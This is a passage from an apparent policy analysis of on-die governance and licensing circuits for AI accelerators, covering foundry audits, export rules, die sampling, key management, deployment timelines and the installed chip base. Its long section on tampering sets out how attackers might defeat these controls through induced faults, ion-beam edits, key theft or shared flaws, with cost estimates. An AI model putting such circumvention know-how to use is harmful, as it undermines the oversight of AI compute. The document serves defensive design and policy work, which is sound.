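Counting the blocks does not prove that they control anything important. A designer could put 10,000 genuine blocks on a part of the chip that AI work never uses. Petrie's audit of the data paths would catch this, but the foundry would struggle to carry it out. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can prohibit foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that even a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. Tracing every data path through an unfamiliar accelerator is harder still.

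An independent auditor could do this at the designer's offices, with access to the code, the layout and the engineers who can explain them, and then sign a certificate containing a hash of the final layout file. A hash is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The foundry would compute the hash of the file it received and compare the two, which takes little time and requires no understanding of the design. Late fixes are common, and each one would change the hash, so the auditor would have to review the change and sign again. A mandate would therefore need enough auditors to respond within days.

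The foundry would still have to know which designs need a certificate, and customers can lie about that.

### The dies that reached Huawei

The United States has restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In late 2024 it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors contained dies made by TSMC. The orders had come through another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. TSMC might face a US fine of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Dutch technology site Tweakers.

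CSIS puts the number of TSMC chips that Huawei obtained through front companies at more than 2 million, though this is an allegation, not an audited count. At a few dozen large dies per wafer, that many chips would take tens of thousands of wafers. If the estimate is even roughly right, TSMC manufactured a restricted design at full commercial volume on orders placed in another company's name.

The Bureau of Industry and Security described several ways this can happen. A customer can misstate what its chip does, or order a die just below a warning threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The warning sign at the time was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit.

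A governance block that required a licence would have made the dies useless to Huawei whoever had ordered them, which customer checks cannot do. But a front company could have claimed that its chip was not an AI accelerator and so did not need the block. The scope of a mandate therefore has to depend on things the foundry can measure itself.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The bureau took that approach in January 2025 with its due diligence rule, which covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, the rule presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre AI chip, which needs an export licence unless an exception applies. A designer, foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption.

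| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| An approved designer | The US government has vetted the company; the first list had 33 names, including NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon |
| An authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, with no parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China; the foundry reports its orders to the bureau |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or it has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion (exports in 2027) or 40 billion (exports from 2029) |
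| An approved packaging company | The same transistor limits; the first list had 24 names |

The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, so it does not have to count transistors or rely on the customer's figure. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die reaches the 30 billion limit. The limit applies to the whole package, so splitting a design into several small dies does not avoid it.

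For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a vetting questionnaire and send the bureau quarterly reports of product names and quantities. Some questions concern signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it goes ahead.

The rule was still in force in 2026. It originally let authorised designers keep that status without further steps until 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the date to 31 December in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After that, a designer will hold the status for only 180 days after it applies to become an approved designer. The rule is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government issued in the same week to require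 licences for AI chips worldwide. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June 2026 that no replacement had appeared.

The due diligence rule affects far more than AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, whose lead author is a former TSMC lawyer, points out that an ordinary 16-nanometre chip can be refused export if nobody acceptable will vouch for it. Morales (2026) reported in November, in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, that TSMC had paused shipments because of US controls on 16- and 14-nanometre chips, threatening supplies for phones, televisions and cars. CSIS also doubts that the bureau has the capacity to enforce the rule, since the foundries collect most of the information but the bureau has to act on it.

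A mandate for governance features could use the rule's test for which chips are covered, but it would have to drop the exemption for trusted designers. NVIDIA is on the approved list, so the company's record exempts its chips from the presumption. Under a mandate, its chips would need the block most, and each new design would need its own certificate.

### Opening a sample of finished chips

A certificate covers the file that the foundry received, so inspectors have to open some chips to confirm what the foundry printed. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a statistical sample, which destroys the sampled chips. A laboratory removes the package, grinds or etches away the die one layer at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the approved layout.

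Imaging is also slow. A large accelerator die has an area of about 800 square millimetres, so one layer at 5 nanometres per pixel is 32 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 100 million pixels a second would need almost four days for one layer, about eight weeks for fifteen layers, and some 45 years for 300 complete chips. Inspectors would therefore image a few chips completely and, on the rest, only small areas chosen at random and kept secret from the manufacturer.

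The number of chips to open depends on how small a violation the inspectors want to catch. If a fraction *p* of chips lack the block and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of chips lack the block and inspectors examine 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% lack it, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

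The total number of chips hardly affects the formula, but it does affect which fraction of bad chips matters. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That is 1% of a million chips, for which 300 samples are enough, or 0.2% of five million, which takes about 1,500. These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a bad chip. If inspections miss half of them, the chance of detecting a bad chip with 300 samples when 1% are bad falls from 95% to 78%.

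Every die from one mask set has the same circuits, so a single well-inspected die is strong evidence about all the others from those masks. Sampling guards against a manufacturer that uses a second mask set for part of its production, perhaps with only one or two layers changed, or that mixes in dies from elsewhere. Chips without the block would then arrive in batches rather than at random. Foundries process wafers in lots, typically of 25, so a lot might hold 1,500 large dies, and a million dies would come from about 670 lots. If one whole lot lacked the block, 670 chips picked at random would include at least one of its dies only 63% of the time, but picking one chip from every lot would always include one. Inspectors should therefore sample by lot, which requires production records they can trust.

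If the manufacturer uses the second mask set to supply a secret buyer, inspectors can't find those chips by sampling, because they are never declared. Finding them requires monitoring the factory itself, by counting the masks made, the wafers that go in and the dies that come out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list monitoring fabrication plants as one way to locate AI chips from the start. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have a strong record in other fields and can cover claims about chip production. Interviews may be a better way than microscopes to find a second mask set, because running one would involve many employees.

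### Hidden access and the authorising keys

Buyers worry about the opposite, that the chip contains more than its maker admits. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, citing claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. NVIDIA denied that any backdoor existed. CSIS compares the dispute with the Clipper chip in the 1990s, when European and Asian firms promoted their alternatives as more private. It also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly out of concern about US control through embedded software. The draft Chip Security Act would prohibit features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, but a foreign buyer would have to trust American courts to enforce the ban.

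Technical evidence would be more convincing. For a guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design so that anyone can study it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The same would work for a security block. Buyers should choose the chips themselves, use a laboratory they trust, and look at the wires going in and out as well as the block itself. A block that receives licences, sends nonces and switches one piece of logic on or off has no reason to be connected to the chip's memory.

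Petrie and Aarne also suggest running some of the checking logic on an FPGA, whose uniform circuits are easier to inspect. The owner can load different but equivalent configurations, so someone planting a hidden circuit in the factory would not know where to put it.

Images of the wiring can also miss some tampering, because a manufacturer can weaken a transistor by changing the impurities in the silicon while leaving the wiring as it was. The random number generator is an obvious target, since a generator that repeats its output would let an insider reuse old licences. Petrie's variant avoids this problem by building each nonce from a serial number and a counter. It would also reassure owners who fear that the nonces could carry stolen data, because they could predict every nonce and block anything else. The rest of the accelerator would remain proprietary, though, and could contain a backdoor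 whether or not the chip had a governance feature.

Buyers also have to trust whoever holds the authorising keys. If one government holds them, it can shut down every customer's chips by refusing to sign, and if it loses them, every chip eventually stops for good. Petrie would guard against loss with secure storage hardware and encrypted backups in different places, and would require a quorum of parties to sign. Several parties can jointly produce one ordinary signature without any of them holding the whole private key, so a quorum would need no extra circuitry on the chip.

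If three of five key holders must sign each license, the system can tolerate two of them being hacked or refusing to sign. An agreement between only two rivals is harder. If either can sign alone, each can license its own chips without limit, and if both must sign, either can stop all the chips. They would need other signatories that both trusted to keep signing in a crisis.

Identity keys raise a similar problem, because whoever keeps the list of genuine chips could add fake ones or leave real ones out. The chip's manufacturer normally supplies that list. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone can see where the lists differ.

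## Testing how well the circuit resists tampering

Once a chip has left the factory, its owner is best placed to attack its governance feature. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem in chip security, which has mostly been to protect owners from outsiders who want their data. Someone who wants to get around a licence can buy several chips, take them to a laboratory and ruin a few while learning how they work.

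### Who the attackers are

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* groups attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

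Ansari grouped attackers by ability. Commercial firms mostly look for weak points in software, such as poorly protected firmware or a mistake in the licence check. Well-funded groups outside government can also physically attack selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can alter circuits or reconstruct a whole design.

Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to stop a secret project outside government, with hardware experts and about $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. His more ambitious goal is for them to withstand a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

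An attacker's technical ability does not always indicate how much it fears discovery. A state secretly cheating on a treaty has government laboratories, but it fears discovery as much as a company does. A smuggler is already hiding the chips, so leaving traces of tampering adds little risk, since anyone who can see the traces has already found the chips.

The number of people involved also matters. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cheat on official emissions tests, as one of the larger known corporate deceptions of this kind. They think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret programme and thousands on an open one. They add that a thief may need to break only one device to steal a valuable AI model, whereas escaping a licensing rule may mean modifying thousands or millions of chips. A licensing feature can therefore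 work even if someone occasionally breaks a chip, as long as breaking the next one costs nearly as much.

### What being on the die adds

An attacker can reach the connections between the accelerator and a separate part on the circuit board. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might feed false data to a plug-in device that reads the accelerator's memory, and that an added part is easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one. Workshops already do similar work. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. A workshop that rebuilt boards could leave out a governance part on the board, but a circuit on the die would stay with the die.

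Firmware has some of the same advantages, because it runs on the die and its signals stay there. Its weak point is the start-up check that the manufacturer signed the firmware. On a chip without the right protections, a well-timed electrical disturbance can make that check pass when it should fail. The H100's security features would not prevent this attack. Ansari quotes a RAND finding that NVIDIA built them for cloud customers who share a machine, and that they do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written for blockchain developers, makes the same criticism of trusted execution environments in general, and adds that users have to trust the manufacturer.

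| | Circuit on the die | Firmware on the die | Part on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an owner could get rid of it | Alter the silicon or find a flaw in the circuit | Make the chip accept other firmware | Remove the part or interfere with its connections |
| Chip stolen before final assembly | Already has the feature | Has the processors, but may lack the required firmware | Lacks the feature |
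| Flaw discovered after sale | Usually permanent | The manufacturer can issue an update | Someone has to replace the part |

The last row gives the main security argument against putting the circuit on the die, which is that a badly designed circuit there is as hard to repair as it is to remove. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a flaw in the hardware security features of AI chips could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

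### Weaknesses and defences

Petrie lists the ways an attacker might defeat his design and a defence for each. The attacks fall into six classes, and the first exploits **logic flaws**, which are mistakes in what the circuit does. Petrie names two such attacks: reusing an old licence, which the nonces prevent, and sending work along a route that has no block, which the layout audit should catch.

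The published design has one logical gap. Petrie's main block sends a random number that does not identify the chip, so an approved customer could pass along requests from smuggled chips as its own. The authoriser could require each request to carry a signature from the chip's identity key, or cap the number of licences per customer. Petrie's paper does not cover the authoriser's decisions, but a regulator would have to choose a fix before tape-out, because an identity signature needs hardware that the main block does not have.

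**Induced faults** are errors that an attacker causes by disturbing the chip while it runs, for example through its power supply or with a laser. Petrie would vary the timing of the checks from block to block, so that one disturbance cannot disrupt them all at once. Petrie would also add detectors that reset a block's allowance to zero. The varied timing matters because the blocks are physically separate but share a power supply.

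A fault also gives the attacker only a limited amount of extra use. Tricking a block into accepting one false licence adds only that licence's allowance, which a restart erases. If the attacker instead corrupted the allowance counter, the counter's size would limit the gain, and a full 47-bit counter would run out after about 26 hours of constant use. Designers should therefore make the counter no larger than the longest licence requires.

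**Physical edits** permanently change a finished die. A focused ion beam machine, which chip companies use to debug their own designs, can cut or add tiny connections. Petrie relies partly on the most common type of machine being too coarse for the smallest features on a modern accelerator. The duplicate allowance counters and the useful transistors beside the security logic make each edit slower and riskier.

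This protection may weaken over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that ion-beam machines and the microscopes used to study chips are getting cheaper. Chipmakers also need to inspect and repair their newest designs, so they will keep paying for better tools. But smaller features and more layers of wiring make it harder to find the right spot.

**Extraction of secrets** does not threaten Petrie's main block, which contains only a public key. This answers part of Ansari's objection that 40,000 transistors leave too little room for defences. Some defences, such as random masking, stop an attacker from working out a secret by measuring the chip's power use, and a circuit that only checks signatures does not need them. The objection still applies to fault detectors and to Petrie's alternative blocks, which do store secrets. Petrie would give every block a different secret, so that extracting one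 does not compromise the other blocks.

Location checks and signed usage reports are more vulnerable because they depend on a private key. Someone who extracted the key could produce false reports on an ordinary computer. The chip would still work normally, so its behaviour would not reveal the theft.

**Compromise during manufacture** is the state threat Ansari takes most seriously, because a weakness added during design or in the factory is in every chip made afterwards. Audits and sampling are the main defence, but they are hardest to apply when a rival state helps build the system. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a state could add a subtle weakness to the enclosure or electrical connections, whose security is hard to prove mathematically.

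**Stealing the authorising keys** requires no tampering with the chips, so an inspector who examined the chips would find nothing wrong. Requiring several keyholders to sign together makes theft harder. If 20 equal batches of chips each had a separate key, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips.

### How much a thousand blocks help

Petrie argues that thousands of blocks give the defender an advantage, because an attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip. In security, the attacker normally has the advantage, since the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

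Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attacker can defeat any one of them with 99% success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.000043, so the attacker would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one unlocked. This number is very sensitive to the success rate per block.

| Success rate per block | Chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks | Chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks |
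|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

The calculation holds only if the remaining 1% of attempts cause permanent damage. Otherwise the attacker can try again, and the extra blocks only slow the attack down. The calculation therefore fits physical edits, where a slip can destroy a circuit, much better than induced faults, which the attacker can often attempt again.

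The calculation also assumes that the chip needs every block. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get around every block and in another that defeating the majority would be enough. An attacker with a 99% chance of defeating each block would expect about ten failures among 1,000 blocks. If the chip still worked with 20 of its blocks locked, the attack would succeed more than 99 times in 100. A chip can work without some of its arithmetic units, so putting blocks on individual units would provide almost none of the security that the calculation predicts.

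The argument depends on attacks on different blocks succeeding or failing independently. But a logic error would be in every copy of the block, and a weakness in the random number generator or the signature scheme would probably affect every copy too. If there is a 5% chance that the blocks share a flaw that an attacker can find and use, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 5%, more than a thousand times the figure for independent blocks. If the blocks were independent and an attack on each had a 99% chance of success, someone who attacked 10,000 chips would probably unlock none or one, whereas a shared flaw would unlock all 10,000.

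Of the six classes of weakness, redundancy helps with induced faults, physical edits and the extraction of secrets, as long as each block has its own secret. It does little about logic flaws or compromise during manufacture, and nothing about stolen keys.

Petrie's mixture of block designs would limit the damage from a flaw in any one design. If half of the 1,000 blocks used a second design and an attacker found a flaw in the first, the attacker would still have to defeat the other 500 blocks. At a 99% success rate per block, the chance of defeating all 500 is about 0.7%, so an attacker would unlock roughly 66 chips out of 10,000 rather than all of them.

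This works only if the designs are truly different. Three of the four that Petrie describes depend on the same kind of random number generator. The serial-number version does not, but Petrie notes that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source it needs to write to its antifuses. All four would also come from the same foundry and probably pass through the same design software. A mandate that requires thousands of blocks should specify how many different designs to use and which components they may share.

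### What an attack would cost

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a feature should make circumvention cost more than it is worth for most attackers in most circumstances, so it does not have to be unbreakable. Tests can use the budget from Petrie's main threat, which is $1 billion spread over 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip.

The rest of this calculation uses invented but plausible figures, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose each smuggled chip costs $40,000. Buying 10,000 uses up $400 million. Spend another $100 million on researching the attack, and $50,000 per chip remains for carrying it out. Suppose also that an editing machine costs $2 million and runs 8,000 hours a year for two years, which works out at $125 an hour. The cost of defeating the feature on each chip is then

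research cost ÷ number of chips + number of blocks × hours per block × $125.

| Method, with 1,000 blocks per chip and $100 million of research | Cost per chip for 10,000 chips | Cost per chip for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Editing each block, one hour per block | $135,000 | $126,000 |
| Editing each block, one minute per block | $12,100 | $3,100 |
| Using a flaw that all blocks share | $10,000 | $1,000 |

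At an hour per block, the project would run out of money long before it reached 10,000 chips. It would also need 625 machines to finish in two years, and a secret project would struggle to buy that many specialised machines without attracting attention. At a minute per block, it would need about 11 machines. The budget covers 10,000 chips only if each block takes 24 minutes or less, or a little over two minutes if each chip has 10,000 blocks. These figures exclude staff and ruined chips, so the real cost would be higher.

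When chips share a flaw, the cost per chip of exploiting it falls with every additional chip, because nearly all the cost is in finding the flaw. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this. If the designs vary, a successful attack works on only some of the chips. If each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again every two years or so. Fixing flaws in new generations helps less with chips that attackers already have, because those keep the old flaw for as long as they run.

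Going from 1,000 to 10,000 blocks makes the attacks in the first two rows of the table much more expensive but doesn't change the cost of the third. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore spend more on finding shared flaws than on adding blocks.

### What testers have found so far

Certification is a poor guide to whether a shared flaw exists. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security certification. They also report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features for confidential computing and secure start-up. Those features are more complicated than a security block, and attackers and researchers have had years to study them.

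Some products have resisted tampering better. In early 2025 four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so it is hard to know how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. Unlocking iPhones was common in the early to mid 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years. Apple achieved this partly by sending fixes to phones already in use, which it could not have done for circuits fixed in the silicon.

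No independent laboratory appears to have published a tampering test of a governance feature on a modern AI die, and such a die may not exist. O'Gara and colleagues write that even ordinary anti-tamper methods have had little testing on high-performance AI chips. Most of the research has been on smartcards and small controllers that use very little power, whereas an accelerator uses hundreds of watts and has several dies in one package.

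Current industry practice will not fill this gap. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies that have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, while the attacker Petrie imagines could spend 10,000 times that amount. CNAS recommended a public prize for breaking the security features of current AI chips, along with government-run teams that attack new designs before anyone relies on them.

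Security blocks could be tested on a small chip made with the same process as the accelerator. The chip could contain a few thousand blocks of each kind, attached to simple logic. The testers should have the full layout, since a state or a well-funded group would eventually reconstruct it. They would need to measure how long each block takes to defeat and how often the attempt destroys the logic beside it. To test whether the blocks are independent, they would also need to check whether a method developed on one block works unchanged on the next.

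Measuring the attack's failure rate precisely enough takes many attempts. If testers defeated 300 blocks in a row without damage, they could say with 95% confidence only that the attack fails less than 1% of the time. That does not settle whether a chip with 1,000 blocks is secure against the attack, because almost no chips survive at a failure rate of 1%, but half do at 0.07%. Ruling out rates above 0.07% with the same confidence would take about 4,300 successes in a row. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a security claim that rests on a few dozen trials, whether they went well or badly for the attacker.

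Even if a thorough test finds no shared flaw, there may be one that the team could not find with the time and money it had, so the test results should include the team's budget.

### Tamper evidence or tamper resistance

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if some attackers cannot afford to defeat it, and tamper-proof if no attacker that matters can afford to. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not stop it. A tamper-responsive measure reacts to the attack, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

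Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence against states, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections do. The agency tries to make sure that a country that diverts nuclear material leaves evidence, rather than making diversion physically impossible. Baker and colleagues similarly hold that verification relying on a chip's own features needs, at minimum, start-up protection that nobody can disable without leaving traces, backed by random inspections. CNAS also treats tamper evidence as the next practical step, with tamper-proofing to follow in later generations.

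Tamper evidence is probably quicker to build than tamper response. Petrie and Aarne expect that a tamper-evident enclosure would not need the battery or self-destruct mechanism that a tamper-responsive one requires. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and continuous video, and data centres usually have cameras. Attackers apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of the accelerators in a working data centre unnoticed would be much harder.

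Imaging a die destroys it, so evidence of tampering has to be visible from outside the chip, and inspectors would normally check a seal or an enclosure around the package. However, an induced fault may not mark the chip, and a stolen authorising key never does. Inspectors also need access to the chips, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a company could report the chips it had tampered with as lost. An inspection agreement should limit how many chips an owner can lose before the losses themselves count as a violation.

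Chips need tamper resistance when no inspector will visit their owners. Tamper evidence doesn't help with 10,000 accelerators in a smuggler's warehouse, and a state that openly leaves an agreement has no reason to hide signs of tampering. In both situations the chip has to stop working, or at least be very expensive to unlock.

Tamper resistance is hard to add around an accelerator. A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it, and a battery that keeps the sensors running when the chip has no power. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to get out through the enclosure. Engineers also need to repair the machines, which is harder if nobody may open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Faulty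 hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions.

False alarms are another drawback. If each enclosure wrongly disabled its chip once in a thousand years, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. A false alarm in one of Petrie's blocks does much less harm, because the detector only resets the allowance and the owner can ask for a new licence. This is a good reason to put as much of the resistance as possible in the die and to use the enclosure mainly for evidence of tampering.

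For domestic rules and treaty verification, tamper evidence with inspections is the better choice for now. The owners have businesses or reputations to lose, inspectors can reach the chips, and a tamper-proof design may never arrive. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. Exported chips that may be smuggled need tamper resistance instead. A regulator could define the required resistance as a measured amount of effort, such as a minimum number of minutes of laboratory work per block, and require a budget for outside teams to search for shared flaws.

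If a state breaks an agreement openly, tamper resistance mostly just delays it. At an hour per block and 1,000 blocks per chip, 100 machines would need more than 12 years to unlock 10,000 chips, and 1,000 machines would need about 15 months. Other governments could use that time to respond, but they would have almost no time if the state already knew of a flaw that all the blocks shared.

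## Chips already made or already designed

A security block would protect only the chips that contain it, even if no laboratory could defeat it. When a mandate began, millions of accelerators would already be in use and several new designs would be under way. A regulator therefore needs to know which of those designs it can still change and how long the older chips will matter.

### What can still change at each stage

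Engineers can add any circuit that fits until they freeze the layout. The main drawback is rework, because they must place, time and check the circuitry around each new block again. This rework grows as tape-out approaches and free space on the die runs out.

After tape-out, the options depend on which masks have to change. The lowest layers of a die form the transistors, and the layers above form the wiring. Engineers usually scatter a few spare logic gates across a die so that they can fix a mistake by changing only the wiring masks. A wiring change could correct a wrongly connected stop signal or replace a wired-in public key, but it could not add a licensing system, because 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks would need about 90 million gates, far more than any designer leaves spare. Adding the blocks would require a complete new mask set and a new round of physical design.

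NVIDIA made a much smaller revision to its Blackwell chip in 2024. It told investors in August that it had changed a mask to raise the proportion of working dies, without altering any function. The press reported a delay of three months or more.

Foundries keep mask prices private, but delay probably costs a chip designer more than new masks do. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $32 billion on one NVIDIA product, the GB300, in the last quarter of 2025. Delaying a product like that by a quarter would defer tens of billions of dollars in sales, although some customers would buy the previous model instead. Designers will therefore resist any mandate that reopens a finished layout.

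After manufacture, nobody can add a circuit to the die. The maker can still change firmware and may be able to set unused fuses, but these changes can only control circuits that are already there. Petrie therefore proposes his blocks for upcoming chip generations and considers firmware the fastest way to get an off-switch.

### The published estimates

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. They get there by adding two periods:

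- One to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs. This is a rough guess, because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedule. They mention sources that put a major architectural change at three years from design to rollout.
- A further 2.7 to 3.9 years, counted from the launch of the new generation, until the old one is no longer useful for frontier development. This comes from Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA's installed computing power, and it would lengthen if the growth of computing power slowed.

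Ansari relays an estimate by Aarne and other co-authors that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that wide enough deployment would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Aarne worked on both estimates, so their similarity is only weak evidence that either is right.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate starts when the manufacturer begins active work, so it excludes the time needed to pass a law, negotiate a treaty or agree on a specification. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, their range for the built-in version would run from autumn 2030 to late 2034. They wanted their own system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. The built-in version would miss most of that construction.

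NVIDIA's history supports the second period. According to Epoch AI, the company's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, first appeared in the installed base in the second quarter of 2020. If Ampere and every later generation had carried a governance feature, older chips would still have provided about half of NVIDIA's installed computing power a year later and 9% after three years.

### How the estimates fit current products

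NVIDIA launched Hopper, the H100's generation, in late 2022, and Epoch AI dates the growth of Blackwell sales to early and mid 2025. The next generation, Rubin, has recently begun shipping, and Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA had recognised no revenue from it by the end of July 2026. So major generations have reached customers in volume roughly two years apart.

If Rubin's successor follows the same schedule, it will sell in volume around the end of 2028. With three years from design to rollout, its engineers are already about a year into the work. If they tape out a year before volume sales, a regulator has until about the end of 2027 to add a block to that design, and the block would have to be ready well before then. A one-year lead time is possible only if the block already exists and the design can still be changed. If the block is left out of Rubin's successor, the next opportunity is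 around the end of 2030, four years from now, at the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's range.

Frequent product launches do not shorten this wait, because companies work on several generations at once. Frequent launches also increase the number of designs that have to change. Google, Amazon and AMD have their own schedules, and new chips will not all have the feature until the slowest company has added it.

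Sales shift quickly to each new generation of chips. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $0.6 billion on the H100 and H200 and more than $47 billion on the newer Blackwell GB200 and GB300. But an old design can stay on sale in some markets for years. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 with more memory, and in April 2026 NVIDIA was preparing to export it to China, more than three years after the H100's launch.

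A mandate therefore has to specify which event triggers it. If it applies to designs taped out after a certain date, companies can keep printing older dies from existing masks. If it applies to every chip sold after that date, companies can no longer sell their current products, including finished stock. The better choice is to set two dates, an early one for new tape-outs and a later one, perhaps two years on, after which nobody may sell chips without the feature.

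### The installed base

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, wrote in 2026 that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The number almost certainly measures computing power rather than chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that sales up to the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were probably in operation, since newly delivered chips take time to install.

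An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. Newer chips count for more than one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. Someone planning to inspect the world's accelerators would therefore have fewer chips to check than the number of H100-equivalents suggests.

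Two extrapolations put the stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, well above its level at the end of 2025. The first starts from shipments in the last quarter of 2025, which total about 4.5 million in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If the 2.5-fold growth continued through September 2026, the total would be about 42 million. The second multiplies a stock of about 15.5 million in September 2025 by the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reports for the past year, which gives 40 million. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, but 40 million is a reasonable figure to plan with.

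Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total.

The remainder is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million of the 20.2 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The Chinese share also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

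Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI catalogue that located 15% of the stock in particular data centres. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites, which is rapid progress but still less than half.

### How fast coverage grows

A simple calculation shows how long a mandate would take to reach most of the world's computing power. Suppose that the stock doubles every *d* months, that every new chip has the feature from some starting date, and that nobody retires a chip. After *t* months the stock has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), but the uncovered part is the same size as on the starting date. The uncovered share is therefore

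2^(−t/d).

If the stock of chips doubles every 10 months, the share without the governance features falls to a half after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and a tenth after about 33. Whatever the doubling time, reaching 90% coverage takes about 3.3 doublings.

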